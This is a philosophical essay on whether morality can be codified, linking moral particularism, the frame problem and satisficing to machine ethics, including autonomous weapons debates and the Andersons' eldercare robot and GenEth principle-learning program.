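The claim that any finite set of rules will leave out something that matters is close to moral particularism. Berker (2007), in *The Particular and the General*, describes particularists as denying that any finite number of finite, exceptionless principles, be it seven or 207, could account for all the truths about right and wrong. Their opponents, the generalists, think that morality does depend on general principles. The two sides disagree about whether morality is *codifiable*, a word that can stand for at least three claims:

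- *The criterion claim*: a finite set of principles, together with the facts, settles which acts are right in every case.
- *The procedure claim*: a finite agent can work out what to do by applying a finite set of principles.
- *The program claim*: some computer program gives the right verdict on every case it receives.

The frame problem threatens the procedure claim much more than the other two, and a well-known moral theory shows why.

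### One principle and endless facts

According to the simplest form of act utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would lead to a greater balance of pleasure over pain. The principle fits in one sentence, but any fact may be relevant to it, much as any belief may bear on any question in Fodor's account of thinking. Even the colour of the walls, which R1D1 wasted time on, matters if a patient with dementia uses it to find her room.

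None of this counts against the criterion claim. Any number of facts can matter, but they all matter because they affect pleasure or pain. The principle, together with the facts about pleasure and pain, settles which acts are right, including acts that nobody will ever evaluate.

Utilitarianism may well be false, as particularists will object, but it still shows that "any fact may be relevant" does not imply "no finite set of principles is complete". The inference needs the further premise that the morally relevant facts do not all get their importance from a few basic considerations. That premise is a claim about morality, and Dennett's robots provide no evidence for it.

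The procedure claim is much less plausible, since no agent could trace all the effects of every alternative in time. Most utilitarian philosophers accept this. Like John Stuart Mill, they treat the principle as a criterion, or *standard*, and leave everyday decisions to *guides* such as "keep your promises". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" may define success but is useless to an investor, who would do better with a diversified portfolio.

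Particularist objections to principles divide along similar lines. In *Moral Generalism*, Väyrynen (2006) distinguishes the complaint that relying on principles distorts people's moral judgment from the complaint that morality lacks the structure that theories of principles give it. An argument that finite agents cannot apply a principle supports the first complaint but doesn't establish the second.

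One further assumption would connect them, namely that nothing is a valid moral standard unless it can guide agents. Some philosophers hold this view, and it may attract those who, like Kant, connect morality with autonomy and rationality. If it is right, a principle that no finite agent can use isn't a moral principle, and the frame problem counts against the criterion claim too. But an agent who roughly estimates the consequences and acts on that estimate is taking some guidance from the utilitarian principle, even if the estimate is sometimes wrong. The assumption therefore refutes utilitarianism only if guidance has to be reliable or complete, which is a demanding requirement for any moral principle.

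The program claim is almost trivially true in one sense. Suppose a machine receives each case as a text of at most 1,000 characters, from an alphabet of 100. The number of possible texts is finite, about 10²⁰⁰⁰, so in the mathematical sense there is a table that pairs each text with the best verdict anyone could give on it, whatever morality is like. That table counts as a program. It would still make mistakes, because two situations can fit the same text and differ in whether the manufacturer has recalled the tablets, but no judge who had only the text could do better. The difficulty is to find a program small enough to build, since the table would have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

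The table would not satisfy a generalist, however. Philosophers on both sides usually accept that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way, a relation they call *supervenience*. It seems to guarantee that some generalisations linking a full description of a situation to a verdict hold without exception. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that these are not moral principles. They are enormous lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and they explain nothing. The program claim could therefore be true even if the criterion claim were false.

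### Relevance without rules

Horgan and Timmons start from human judgment instead of machines. Their argument builds on work that Horgan did with John Tienson on thinking in general, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Competent moral judgment depends on a great deal of background information, any of which may bear on the case.
2. A system that applies programmable rules to representations cannot take so much information into account in a manageable time, as the frame problem shows.
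3. People do take it into account, so their judgment cannot work only in that way.
4. People can therefore master morality without a set of exceptionless principles that covers all of it.
5. This makes it more plausible that no such set exists.

Their example for the first step comes from Horgan and Timmons's *Illuminating Reasons*, a plan for a book on moral experience. Nicholas, a professor, is leaving his office for the library to finish an article due the next day. He sees Tom, a struggling student in his logic class, coming up the stairs the day before the final exam. Tom hasn't seen him. Nicholas hesitates for an instant, then goes back into his office to help, though he knows he has no obligation to.

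Nicholas knew that Tom needed at least a C to graduate and had a job waiting that required a diploma. He also knew that Tom had missed several appointments but was not a manipulator, and that the editors would be annoyed but would very likely still print an article that arrived a day or two late. He had no time to go through all this, but he could have cited any of it if asked, and he would have regarded it as part of his justification. If the editors had been certain to drop the article, or if Tom had been taking the course for fun, going to the library might have been the better choice.

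Horgan and Timmons compare this with getting a joke. To find "A man walked into a bar. Ouch." funny, a listener has to know that bars serve drinks, that a bar can also be a metal rod, that walking into one hurts, and that many jokes begin this way. Listeners don't run through these facts before laughing, but they already understand why the joke is funny when they laugh.

Their explanation is that much of what we know influences our judgment without our representing it at the time. They call such information *morphological content*, since it belongs to the form of the cognitive system. Similarly, a mechanical coin sorter uses the widths of its slots to drop each coin into the right tube, without consulting a list of diameters. Horgan (2012) argues from the frame problem that people could not form beliefs competently without relying extensively on morphological content, and that they therefore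 do rely on it. If information can take effect without retrieval, a mind need not retrieve each item to check whether it is relevant, which is where R2D1 got stuck.

Horgan and Timmons (2007), in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, argue that moral principles can be morphological too. They are responding to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that people usually judge by gut feeling and make up their reasons afterwards. Horgan and Timmons reply that the information in moral principles is part of the standing structure of a person's mind and helps to produce judgments automatically. Part of their evidence is that giving reasons for a judgment does not feel jarring. This is rather weak evidence, because people who invent a reason without realising it presumably don't find it jarring either. Nicholas could answer questions easily, which shows that he had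 the information but doesn't prove that it caused his decision.

Horgan and Timmons call their position a qualified form of generalism, and they are not particularists in the full sense. If asked to justify himself, Nicholas could cite a principle that, all else equal, it is better to help when something as important as a student's future is at stake, even if one then fails to meet a less important commitment. On their view, such principles have real authority but also have exceptions, which are too varied for any exceptionless principle to systematise.

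The second step of the argument is open to doubt, since it generalises from the systems that researchers had tried. Default reasoning avoids some of the unnecessary work. It let the care robot collect tablets without first ruling out sea monsters, for example. A computer can also simulate a neural network by applying rules to numbers, none of which need stand for a promise or an injury. Horgan and Tienson (1994) allow for this sort of possibility by changing the level at which they describe the mind. They replace the algorithm of classical cognitive science with a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to mathematical laws, as a pendulum's does. The second step may then be true of rules about promises and injuries, but that doesn't show that no program can do the job, so the program claim is unaffected.

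The inference from how people judge to what morality is like is weaker still. A fielder can catch a ball without knowing any mechanics, but the ball's path still follows from a few short equations. Similarly, people might judge well without representing the principles that make their judgments true. The argument undermines one reason for believing in a complete code, which is that nobody could be morally competent without one. This is a gain for particularists, and it fits the cautious wording of *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*.

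### McDowell and the number series

Thirty years before that paper, McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that a mature moral outlook cannot be codified. On his account, a kind person reliably sees what kindness requires in a situation. However carefully she tried to write down what she knows as a set of rules, McDowell thought, she would find cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind about anything. He held that she knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person", and not by applying universal principles.

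McDowell thinks people resist this because of a prejudice about reason, that anyone who acts consistently must be guided by a formula. To weaken this prejudice, he uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil gets it right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. We are confident that most pupils will write 1002, and McDowell thinks this confidence rests on shared training and a shared sense of what counts as the same. If even adding 2 depends on such things, we cannot demand a formula before we accept that the kind person is consistent.

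This point about how to continue a rule differs from the point about relevance. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr that helps to separate them. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps, but they ate the daisies on the dining table. Her rules failed because she had left something out, which is the relevance problem. If she had also forbidden eating the daisies, one could still ask whether a boy who chews a petal and spits it out has broken the rule. That question is closer to Wittgenstein's, because it is about what a stated rule requires.

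Wittgenstein's point applies to every rule, so it cannot show that morality is less codifiable than arithmetic. It doesn't stop a pocket calculator from adding 2 to 1000 correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if this were all there was to particularism, particularism would be true wherever we apply concepts. It would also do little harm to traditional moral theory, since Kantians would be content for their supreme principle to have the same standing as *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

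McDowell's case against a moral code therefore rests on his other observation, that good judges keep finding exceptions. This evidence is not decisive, because the exceptions to familiar rules might all follow from some deeper principle that nobody has stated. People can also simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar has rules. Horgan and Timmons mention the sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sounds like nonsense but is grammatical, since "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase catch mice". The rules of grammar are right about this sentence despite the first impression, and a moral principle might likewise be right when its verdict seems mistaken to a good judge.

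McDowell also appeals to hard cases, in an argument that the lecture handout *Virtue and reason III* (2019) summarises. In some disputes we run out of reasons and can only say "You just don't see it." If moral reasoning were deduction from principles we had already learned, such cases would only seem hard because we had not been clever enough to work out the answer. If they really are hard, we should give up the deductive picture. This argument works against the view that we already have the complete code. It does not affect the criterion claim, because a case can be hard for people who don't know the right principle or, as utilitarians would expect, don't know enough about the consequences.

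### The argument from learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an argument for generalism that does not depend on any particular principle. A child learns the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then applies it to new cases in ways that other people understand. If wrong acts had nothing in common that one could describe in non-moral terms, no set of examples would teach her how to apply the word to new cases. Since she does learn, there must be a pattern, which one could in principle state. Supervenience alone would not establish this, since it is compatible with a shapeless list of cases, which the argument from learning is supposed to rule out.

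McDowell replies that the pattern may be visible only to someone who shares the moral outlook. Cruel acts share their cruelty, but a person who did not care about suffering might be unable to tell from a list of examples which new acts belonged on it. In his view, moral concepts are "shapeless" to people outside that outlook, which is the idea Tsu used against Herman's rules of salience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the weaker version, no non-moral pattern is part of the *meaning* of "cruel". Someone who knew which acts were cruel might still discover such a pattern, much as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. In the stronger version, there is no pattern to discover. Particularists need the stronger version, but reflection on moral concepts doesn't seem enough to establish it.

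Other particularists say more about the skill than about the pattern. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, once described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. This explains almost nothing about how people learn the skill. Another suggestion, which the encyclopedia also reports, is that moral skill covers a wide range of cases but can fail in completely new circumstances. This seems more promising, because if our competence has limits, we can explain it without assuming a pattern that extends to every possible case.

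The argument from learning supports the program claim better than the criterion claim. A child has a finite brain and a finite number of lessons, so what she has learned presumably has a finite description, even if it is only a very long list of the connections between her neurons. Such a description might predict her verdicts perfectly without containing anything a generalist would recognise as a principle. It would also capture her mistakes. To derive a code for morality itself from it, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to assume that competent speakers' use of moral words, perhaps after correction and reflection, settles what is right. The encyclopedia suggests that their argument may amount to a version of the view that the meanings of moral words commit us to specific principles, which few particularists would grant.

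### What particularists deny

Particularists have usually relied on holism about reasons, but the compost heap example showed that a finite set of principles can allow for holism. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, finds this compatibility too obvious to have been the real issue. He suggests that Dancy's target is the assumption that nothing can be a reason unless some features are reasons in themselves, whatever the circumstances. One can reject that assumption and keep a completely general theory. On one version of divine command theory, for example, everything wrong is wrong because God forbids it, but no act is wrong in itself, not even disobeying God.

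Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to cover every case would be "cosmic accidents". A physicist who found that every planet had a prime number of moons might likewise call it an accident and not look for a law. But a divine command theory, if true, would explain why each wrong act was wrong, so it is hard to see why it would be an accident. Whether a complete set of principles would be accidental depends on what makes acts right, and neither holism nor the frame problem settles that.

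Berker thinks that particularists have a more serious problem. They talk of reasons that count for and against an act, which suggests some way of combining them. If helping a friend counts 3 points in favour and the lie it requires counts 2 against, the simplest method is to add the numbers and approve the act. Particularists deny that any finite formula, additive or not, derives the verdict from the reasons in every case. Berker argues that it is then unclear what "counts in favour" means, because a reason makes no predictable difference to the verdict. If particularists accept a formula, they are committed to numerous exceptionless principles.

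This dilemma seems strong against Dancy but weaker against McDowell, who, according to Berker, openly disavows particularism about reasons in conversation. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends McDowell's idea that moral requirements can "silence" other considerations. For someone who sees a child drowning, the price of his shoes stops being a consideration, so he does not weigh it against her life. Silencing resembles what Dennett wanted from his robots, which had to ignore most of what they knew without first examining it. But silencing describes how a good person sees a situation once she has understood it, and a designer would still want to know how she came to see it that way.

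Recent work disagrees about how much codification particularism rejects. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, objects that McDowell used "codification" too narrowly, to mean exhaustive principles from which one could deduce what to do. Sukristiono also counts looser generalisations as codification, such as "other things equal, lying is wrong", and takes particularism to oppose both kinds. On this definition, Horgan and Timmons count as opponents of particularism, although they agree with McDowell that there is no exceptionless code.

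Two other proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keep more of the generalisations. Constantine Sandis suggested in 2021 that "be kind" may hold without exception even though "always act kindly" does not, so one can be a generalist about virtues and a particularist about what to do. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to sentences such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which is true even though most mosquitoes do not carry it. If "stealing is wrong" is a sentence of this kind, a machine could have a finite list of such principles, all true, and still be unable to determine from the list whether a given case was an exception.

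### From uncodifiable morality to machines

Berker reports that critics of a single supreme principle often add that one could not program morality into a computer. The best-known argument of this kind concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser presented it in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They understand codifiability as the claim that the true moral theory can be written as universal rules that a morally uneducated person could competently apply in any situation. Like McDowell, they think this claim is false and that a moral agent therefore needs judgment as well as rules.

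They then argue that such judgment requires at least one of four abilities: bringing one's principles and particular judgments into balance, perceiving facts as moral considerations, using moral imagination, or having moral experiences with a certain felt quality. They think robots cannot have any of these, even in principle, and so cannot replicate human moral judgment.

The argument is persuasive for a weapon that follows explicit rules. Suppose its rule is to attack men who fire weapons and are not surrendering. It detects a dozen men firing rifles into the air, and they are guests at a wedding. The designers can add an exception for weddings, but funerals, football victories and hunting parties will need exceptions too. A soldier with ordinary judgment would notice the musicians and the children and hold fire without a rule about either.

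But Purves and colleagues reject a strong form of the procedure claim, and the program claim could still be true. A trained network, such as the small ones Marcello Guarini used to classify moral cases, does not apply a list of rules that an uneducated person could follow. To rule out such systems, Purves and colleagues need their further claim that machines cannot have the four abilities. That claim is about perception, imagination and consciousness, and neither the frame problem nor the failure of moral codes establishes it.

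Seo and Thorson's assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. They provisionally accept a version of the Church–Turing thesis, on which a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything that is computable in the physical world. They also assume that human moral reasoning is computation, with no uniquely human quality. If both assumptions are correct, some program can reproduce the judgment of the soldier at the wedding. Neither assumption is proven, but anyone who says machines cannot *in principle* judge as people do has to reject at least one of them or show that producing the same judgments is not enough.

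Purves and colleagues take up that last option in a second argument, which does not depend on codifiability. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He kills only legitimate targets, but something is wrong with his conduct because he acts for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon, they argue, cannot act for the right reasons either, even if its decisions are as good as a good soldier's or better. Their other example, a sociopath who feels nothing about the people he kills, is a closer comparison, since the weapon has no hatred. They present this as one consideration against such weapons, which others could outweigh. If a weapon killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, that would be a weighty consideration in its favor.

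Michael Robillard replied to both arguments in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). He thinks they depend on an incoherent picture of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the weapon is a genuine agent and can be responsible, or it is more like an institution in physical form, and the real decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it. The second description fits a rule-following weapon well, but it makes the frame problem worse for those people, because they have to decide in advance about a wedding they know nothing about.

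With Brian Talbot, Purves and Jenkins later argued in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that robots are not moral agents, so the duties and prohibitions that bind people do not apply to them. They concluded that robots should act like consequentialists even if consequentialism is false, though it may sometimes be wrong to build robots that do so. Such a robot would have a short, fully stated criterion, but like any other utilitarian agent, it could not check everything that the criterion makes relevant.

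Another objection to moral machines would apply even if somebody wrote down a complete moral code. Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023) replies to Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2020 that nobody can build such machines because ethics is more complex, more personal and in many ways more subjective than machine ethicists tend to acknowledge. If the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, a machine's advice would lack some of that force even if it were always right. This may be a good reason not to ask a machine for advice about one's marriage, but it is a weaker reason not to use a care robot that only has to notice when a patient has been taking her tablets from an old packet.

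McKeever and Ridge, who defend moral principles, also deny that good agents follow an algorithm. A review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people might sometimes act much better if they did. It sketches a procedure in which the agent checks the situation again for anything left out, returns to the first step if a previously unnoticed feature becomes salient, and recalls principles it has followed before. A person could use this as a checklist, but a machine would still need some way for the right features to become salient, so the instruction to look for unnoticed features leaves most of the moral frame problem unsolved.

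Even a program that solved this problem would be hard to recognise. Seo and Thorson point out that being able in principle to rewrite an ethical rule as code is different from knowing that one has done so. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that whether someone is following a rule correctly depends on the practice of a community that uses it. An engineer can check a calculator against the shared practice of people who use arithmetic. But many ethical rules have no widely agreed community to consult, and two groups of competent people may disagree about whether the machine has made a mistake.

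## Limiting the search: stopping rules and restricted tasks

People leave most facts unexamined without first showing that they are irrelevant, and they are often right to do so. Yet premises (3) and (4) of the argument seem to put every moral agent in a position like that of Dennett's robot R2D1, which would not ignore a fact until it had shown that the fact was irrelevant. A finite agent cannot check everything, so it needs a relevance test to choose what to check. Dennett's *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986) asks how agents with too little time and too much information should make moral decisions.

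### Mill's almanac

Critics of utilitarianism have long objected that nobody has time to calculate the effects of an act before doing it. Mill answered in 1861 that sailors have no time to calculate the positions of the stars either. They carry the *Nautical Almanac*, whose tables astronomers have worked out in advance. Similarly, he thought, people go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. Utilitarians who treat their principle only as a criterion of right action still rely on this reply.

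Dennett thinks the comparison fails in three ways. No ethical theory has the near-universal acceptance that astronomy has. Moral philosophers also lack a practical method of calculation like the one astronomers use. And nobody has ever derived the everyday rules from the theory that is supposed to justify them. The closest thing to a derivation he can find is political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on Tit for Tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. Axelrod's result holds only under conditions that occur occasionally in real life.

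Dennett prefers to compare ethics with a weather bureau that has a proven method for forecasting tomorrow's weather, but one that takes a month to run on a bank of supercomputers. The forecasters would have to go by their aching joints and the colour of the evening sky. Their forecasts might be quite good, but not because of the method. In the same way, "keep your promises" may be an excellent rule, but no utilitarian has done the calculation that would prove it. This does not count against the criterion claim, but it means that no one has yet used the criterion to produce a short list of things to check.

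Chess programs are also short of time. They look a limited number of moves ahead, estimate how good each position is and drop the unpromising lines. A position that looks good at the fifth move may look disastrous at the seventh, so programmers make the program look past any series of captures until the board is quiet. They can tune these estimates because a game of chess ends, and checkmate settles which moves were good. Dennett argues that life has nothing like checkmate and no quiet position that we can trust. His example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. If a plan might lead to such an accident, a utilitarian would have to give the accident a value. Dennett says nobody knew seven years later whether that value should be positive or negative. The accident might, for instance, have prevented a worse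 one by making operators more careful.

The example is less damaging than Dennett suggests. An engineer deciding whether to ignore a warning light doesn't need to know how the history of nuclear power will turn out. If the distant effects of a meltdown are as likely to be good as bad, a utilitarian can leave them out and count the foreseeable ones, which are terrible. But the example does show that a search for consequences has no natural end, so the agent has to decide where to stop.

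Dennett does not think Kantians escape the difficulty. Like the care robot that called a tablet a sweet, they seem to have an "inexhaustible supply" of maxims to test.

### Choosing among 250,000 applicants

To find out how people actually cope, Dennett invented a moral problem. A philosophy department has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 applications, each with a long dossier, and every applicant has a right to equal consideration. At an hour per dossier, reading them all would take one person about 125 working years. Hiring enough readers to meet the deadline would bankrupt the fund, so nobody would get the fellowship.

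When Dennett put the problem to colleagues, they tended to settle on much the same plan. The department makes a first cut using a few criteria that are easy to check, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses and the weight of the dossier. It draws lots to reduce the remaining applicants to 50 or 100. A committee then reads those dossiers carefully and votes. Dennett finds five features in this plan that he thinks are common to all decisions under time pressure:

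1. The department cannot possibly consider everything, even though it has all the information it needs.
2. It uses cut-off rules that it knows to be second-rate. Grades are a poor guide to promise, though a better one than the weight of a dossier, which is itself better than the number of letters in a surname.
3. It leaves part of the task to chance, while remaining responsible for the result.
4. It then examines what chance has produced and tries to make a presentable decision out of it.
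5. Anyone can point out afterwards what it should have done, but it lets the result stand and goes on to other things.

The plan will probably miss the best candidate. If the first cut leaves 5,000 people, including the best one, a lottery for 100 places gives that person a 2% chance of reaching the committee. Some of the rejected candidates could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner. Dennett thinks the department might still be right to feel that it could not have decided better at the time.

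Dennett calls this pattern *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He believes it occurs at every level of decision-making. At the meeting about the fellowship, the chair ignores several members who may have good ideas. One of those members, wondering whether to protest, blocks out some of her own thoughts so that she can follow the discussion. Dennett sees similar shortcuts in models of perception and even in the way natural selection designed us.

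If he is right, a moral agent does not have to consider everything or show that it can safely ignore the rest. The department knows that it is probably discarding the best application. It cannot prove that any single dossier is safe to ignore, but it has good reason to think that its procedure is better than the alternatives.

Premise (4) is somewhat stronger than this suggests. The first cut is a crude test of relevance, even though the lottery is not, because somebody had to know that grades have more to do with promise than surnames do. The department could do without that knowledge by holding a pure lottery, but a robot that chose at random which effects of its actions to consider would do very badly. If R1 had drawn ten effects out of a million, it would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of considering the bomb.

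The department also knows what question it has to answer. Dennett points out that most ethical theories can easily tell a passer-by what to do on hearing a drowning man cry for help. It is much harder to explain how anyone comes to have only one cry to answer, since we hear a thousand every day, along with information on how we could help. He thinks we cope by relying on defaults that keep our attention on our current projects. He calls these defaults "indefensible", but doubts that finite beings could do without them.

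### Rules that end deliberation

A good decision at the department's meeting requires members who raise the right considerations and some way to make them stop. Dennett imagines the members as reasonable specialists, each protecting certain interests. The chair cannot silence them with an arbitrary order, because they would ask whether the order was wise. If the chair announced a policy against questioning orders, they would ask the same about the policy. The regress resembles the one in premise (5), with justifications in place of tests of relevance. Dennett answers that at some point the agent simply has to stop asking.

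Dennett calls remarks that end deliberation *conversation-stoppers*, such as "But that would be murder", "But that would be to break a promise" and "But that would do more harm than good". Each gives reasonable people a reason they accept and discourages them from thinking further. The principles behind these remarks might not survive long scrutiny, but they usually survive long enough to settle a decision. On this view, rules are valuable because they end deliberation, and an agent with some rules does better than an agent with none, even if nobody can prove that the rules are the best ones.

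Thinking longer can even make things worse. Dennett borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems obvious until one wonders whether somebody else might have doubts. A player who thinks each of the other 19 is 99% likely to refrain can expect about $826 from refraining. If further thought lowers her estimate of that likelihood to 88%, she can expect only about $88 and would do better to push. Twenty people who followed a rule against pushing without questioning it would get $1,000 each.

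Dennett doesn't want any rule to be entirely beyond reconsideration, so he expects an uneasy and temporary balance between reflection and dogma. A rule-following machine could strike this balance fairly easily if it treated its rules as final while acting and its designers reconsidered them later.

But Dennett also warns that an agent may have the right rules, all the information and good intentions, and still do the wrong thing if it doesn't find what it needs and use it in time. "But that would be murder" stops a conversation only if somebody has realised that it would be murder. Similarly, R1 would still have pulled out the wagon even with a rule against blowing up batteries.

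Stopping rules therefore limit how long an agent searches, but they don't determine what it finds. Dennett's department relies on colleagues who raise the right considerations straight away and waste no time on irrelevant ones. He does not explain how to build such colleagues. In a footnote, he says that anyone who expects a straightforward way of instilling such habits of thought is making the same complacent assumption that hid the frame problem from philosophers of knowledge. He is equally impatient with the advice to rely on a virtuous person's judgment, because it doesn't explain how she judges.

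### A robot with ten perceptions

Machine ethicists can make the search much shorter by giving a machine only one job. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have defended this approach since the early 2000s. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview with the Andersons, the philosophers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos asked them about a "Moral Frame Problem", namely whether a finite set of principles could enable a machine to recognise every situation that calls for ethical analysis.

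Susan Anderson answered that, for the foreseeable future, such machines will probably work in particular domains, each with a limited number of ethically relevant features. She added that a machine never has to decide whether a situation is ethically significant, because there are always better and worse things to do, and it can apply its principle to every action, however trivial. This second point answers the question as the interviewers put it, but the machine would still have to know which features of each situation to feed into the principle.

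*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes an eldercare robot with only ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". The robot has six possible actions and seven duties. At each moment, it uses its perceptions to score every action on every duty, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it. The table below gives the scores from the paper's worked example. It leaves out the duties to prevent harm, to prevent lack of interaction and to prevent immobility, on which every action scores 0.

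| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify someone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot then uses a principle to rank the actions, and in this case it reminds the patient. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports that researchers ran such a system in simulation and on a physical robot.

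If each of the ten perceptions is either present or absent, the robot can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. It needs only 42 scores in each, so it can consider everything it is able to perceive. Premise (3) poses no problem for such a robot because it needs no test of relevance.

However, the robot is fast because its designers chose what it would perceive, and so settled most questions of relevance before switching it on. When the patient with the old packet in her handbag turns down the robot's offer, the robot will register "refused medication". None of its ten perceptions covers the packet or her plea not to inform her son.

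### Learning a principle from six cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) presents a program that lets an ethicist share these decisions with the designers. The program starts with no features and works out the relevant features, duties and a principle in dialogue with the ethicist. The ethicist describes a case with two possible actions, says which is better, and names the features that make it so.

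Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist enters six cases and scores both options, taking control and leaving the driver in control, on five duties. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one:

| Situation | Better option | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
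|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver changes lane to avoid an object | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of an empty lane | Take | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital with a passenger | Leave | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a vehicle close behind | Take | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
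| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person | Take | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Every case also has a mirror image, with the signs reversed, which represents the false claim that the worse option is better. GenEth searches for a principle that accepts all the cases and rejects all the mirror images. It starts with a principle that accepts everything and raises the minimum differences until the principle rejects the mirror images. If this also excludes a genuine case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it.

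After the first case, the principle is that an option is better if its autonomy score is no more than 1 point lower. The weaving driver breaks this principle, since taking control is right although it costs 2 points of autonomy. GenEth therefore learns a new version, on which an option is better if it gains at least 1 point for staying in lane, or if it loses no more than 1 point on either lane or autonomy. The third case fits this version already, but it introduces two new duties, concerning speed and harm. After all six cases, an option is better if at least one of these clauses is true of it:

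- It is at least 1 point better at staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at avoiding a collision.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point better at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on any of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

An earlier program by the Andersons, MedEthEx, used the same kind of method for patients who refuse treatment. With three duties there were 18 possible cases, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. Anderson and colleagues report the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and either harms the patient at all or means giving up a great benefit.

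GenEth can also detect that a relevant feature is missing. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program treats this as a contradiction. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing one. This helps modestly with the problem of normative relevance, since the recalled tablets that defeated a default rule would produce such a contradiction. But the program detects the gap only when somebody enters a case that exposes it, and the ethicist still has to identify the missing feature.

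The Andersons tested GenEth's principles in four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions, about 60% of them drawn from the training cases. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances (88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances (85%). On every question, at least three of the five agreed with the program.

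This result supports the principles, but it is weak evidence that the program can find what is relevant, because each question gave the ethicists a situation that somebody had already described. The Andersons believe that agreement would improve if they reworded the questions to reflect the ethical features more directly. It probably would, but the new wording would point out even more of the relevant features to everyone who took the test.

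### Where to draw the line

Michael Anderson replied to the interviewers that the problem of overlooking what is morally relevant applies to every autonomous agent, including humans. Because their abilities are finite, he said, they will all make mistakes and, he hopes, learn from them. McDermott had defended classical AI in much the same way.

This parity reply rightly excuses a robot for omissions that a competent person might also make, but only for those. We don't blame a nurse for not knowing about a packet hidden in a handbag, so it would be odd to call a robot a moral failure for the same ignorance. But we would blame a nurse who heard the patient's plea about her son and gave it no thought. Nor does the reply excuse R1's failure to realise that the bomb would come out with the wagon, because a competent person would have realised it.

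Jerry Fodor's rejoinder, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that human limitations may justify restricting the information an agent considers, but they do not determine where a designer should draw the boundary. Two agents can each consider a hundred facts out of a million, and one may pick relevant facts while the other considers the colour of the walls. Both have limits, so having limits cannot explain the difference. The rejoinder seems correct, and it also applies to satisficing, because the rule "stop when the plan is good enough" helps only if the facts already considered are a fair guide to whether the plan is good enough.

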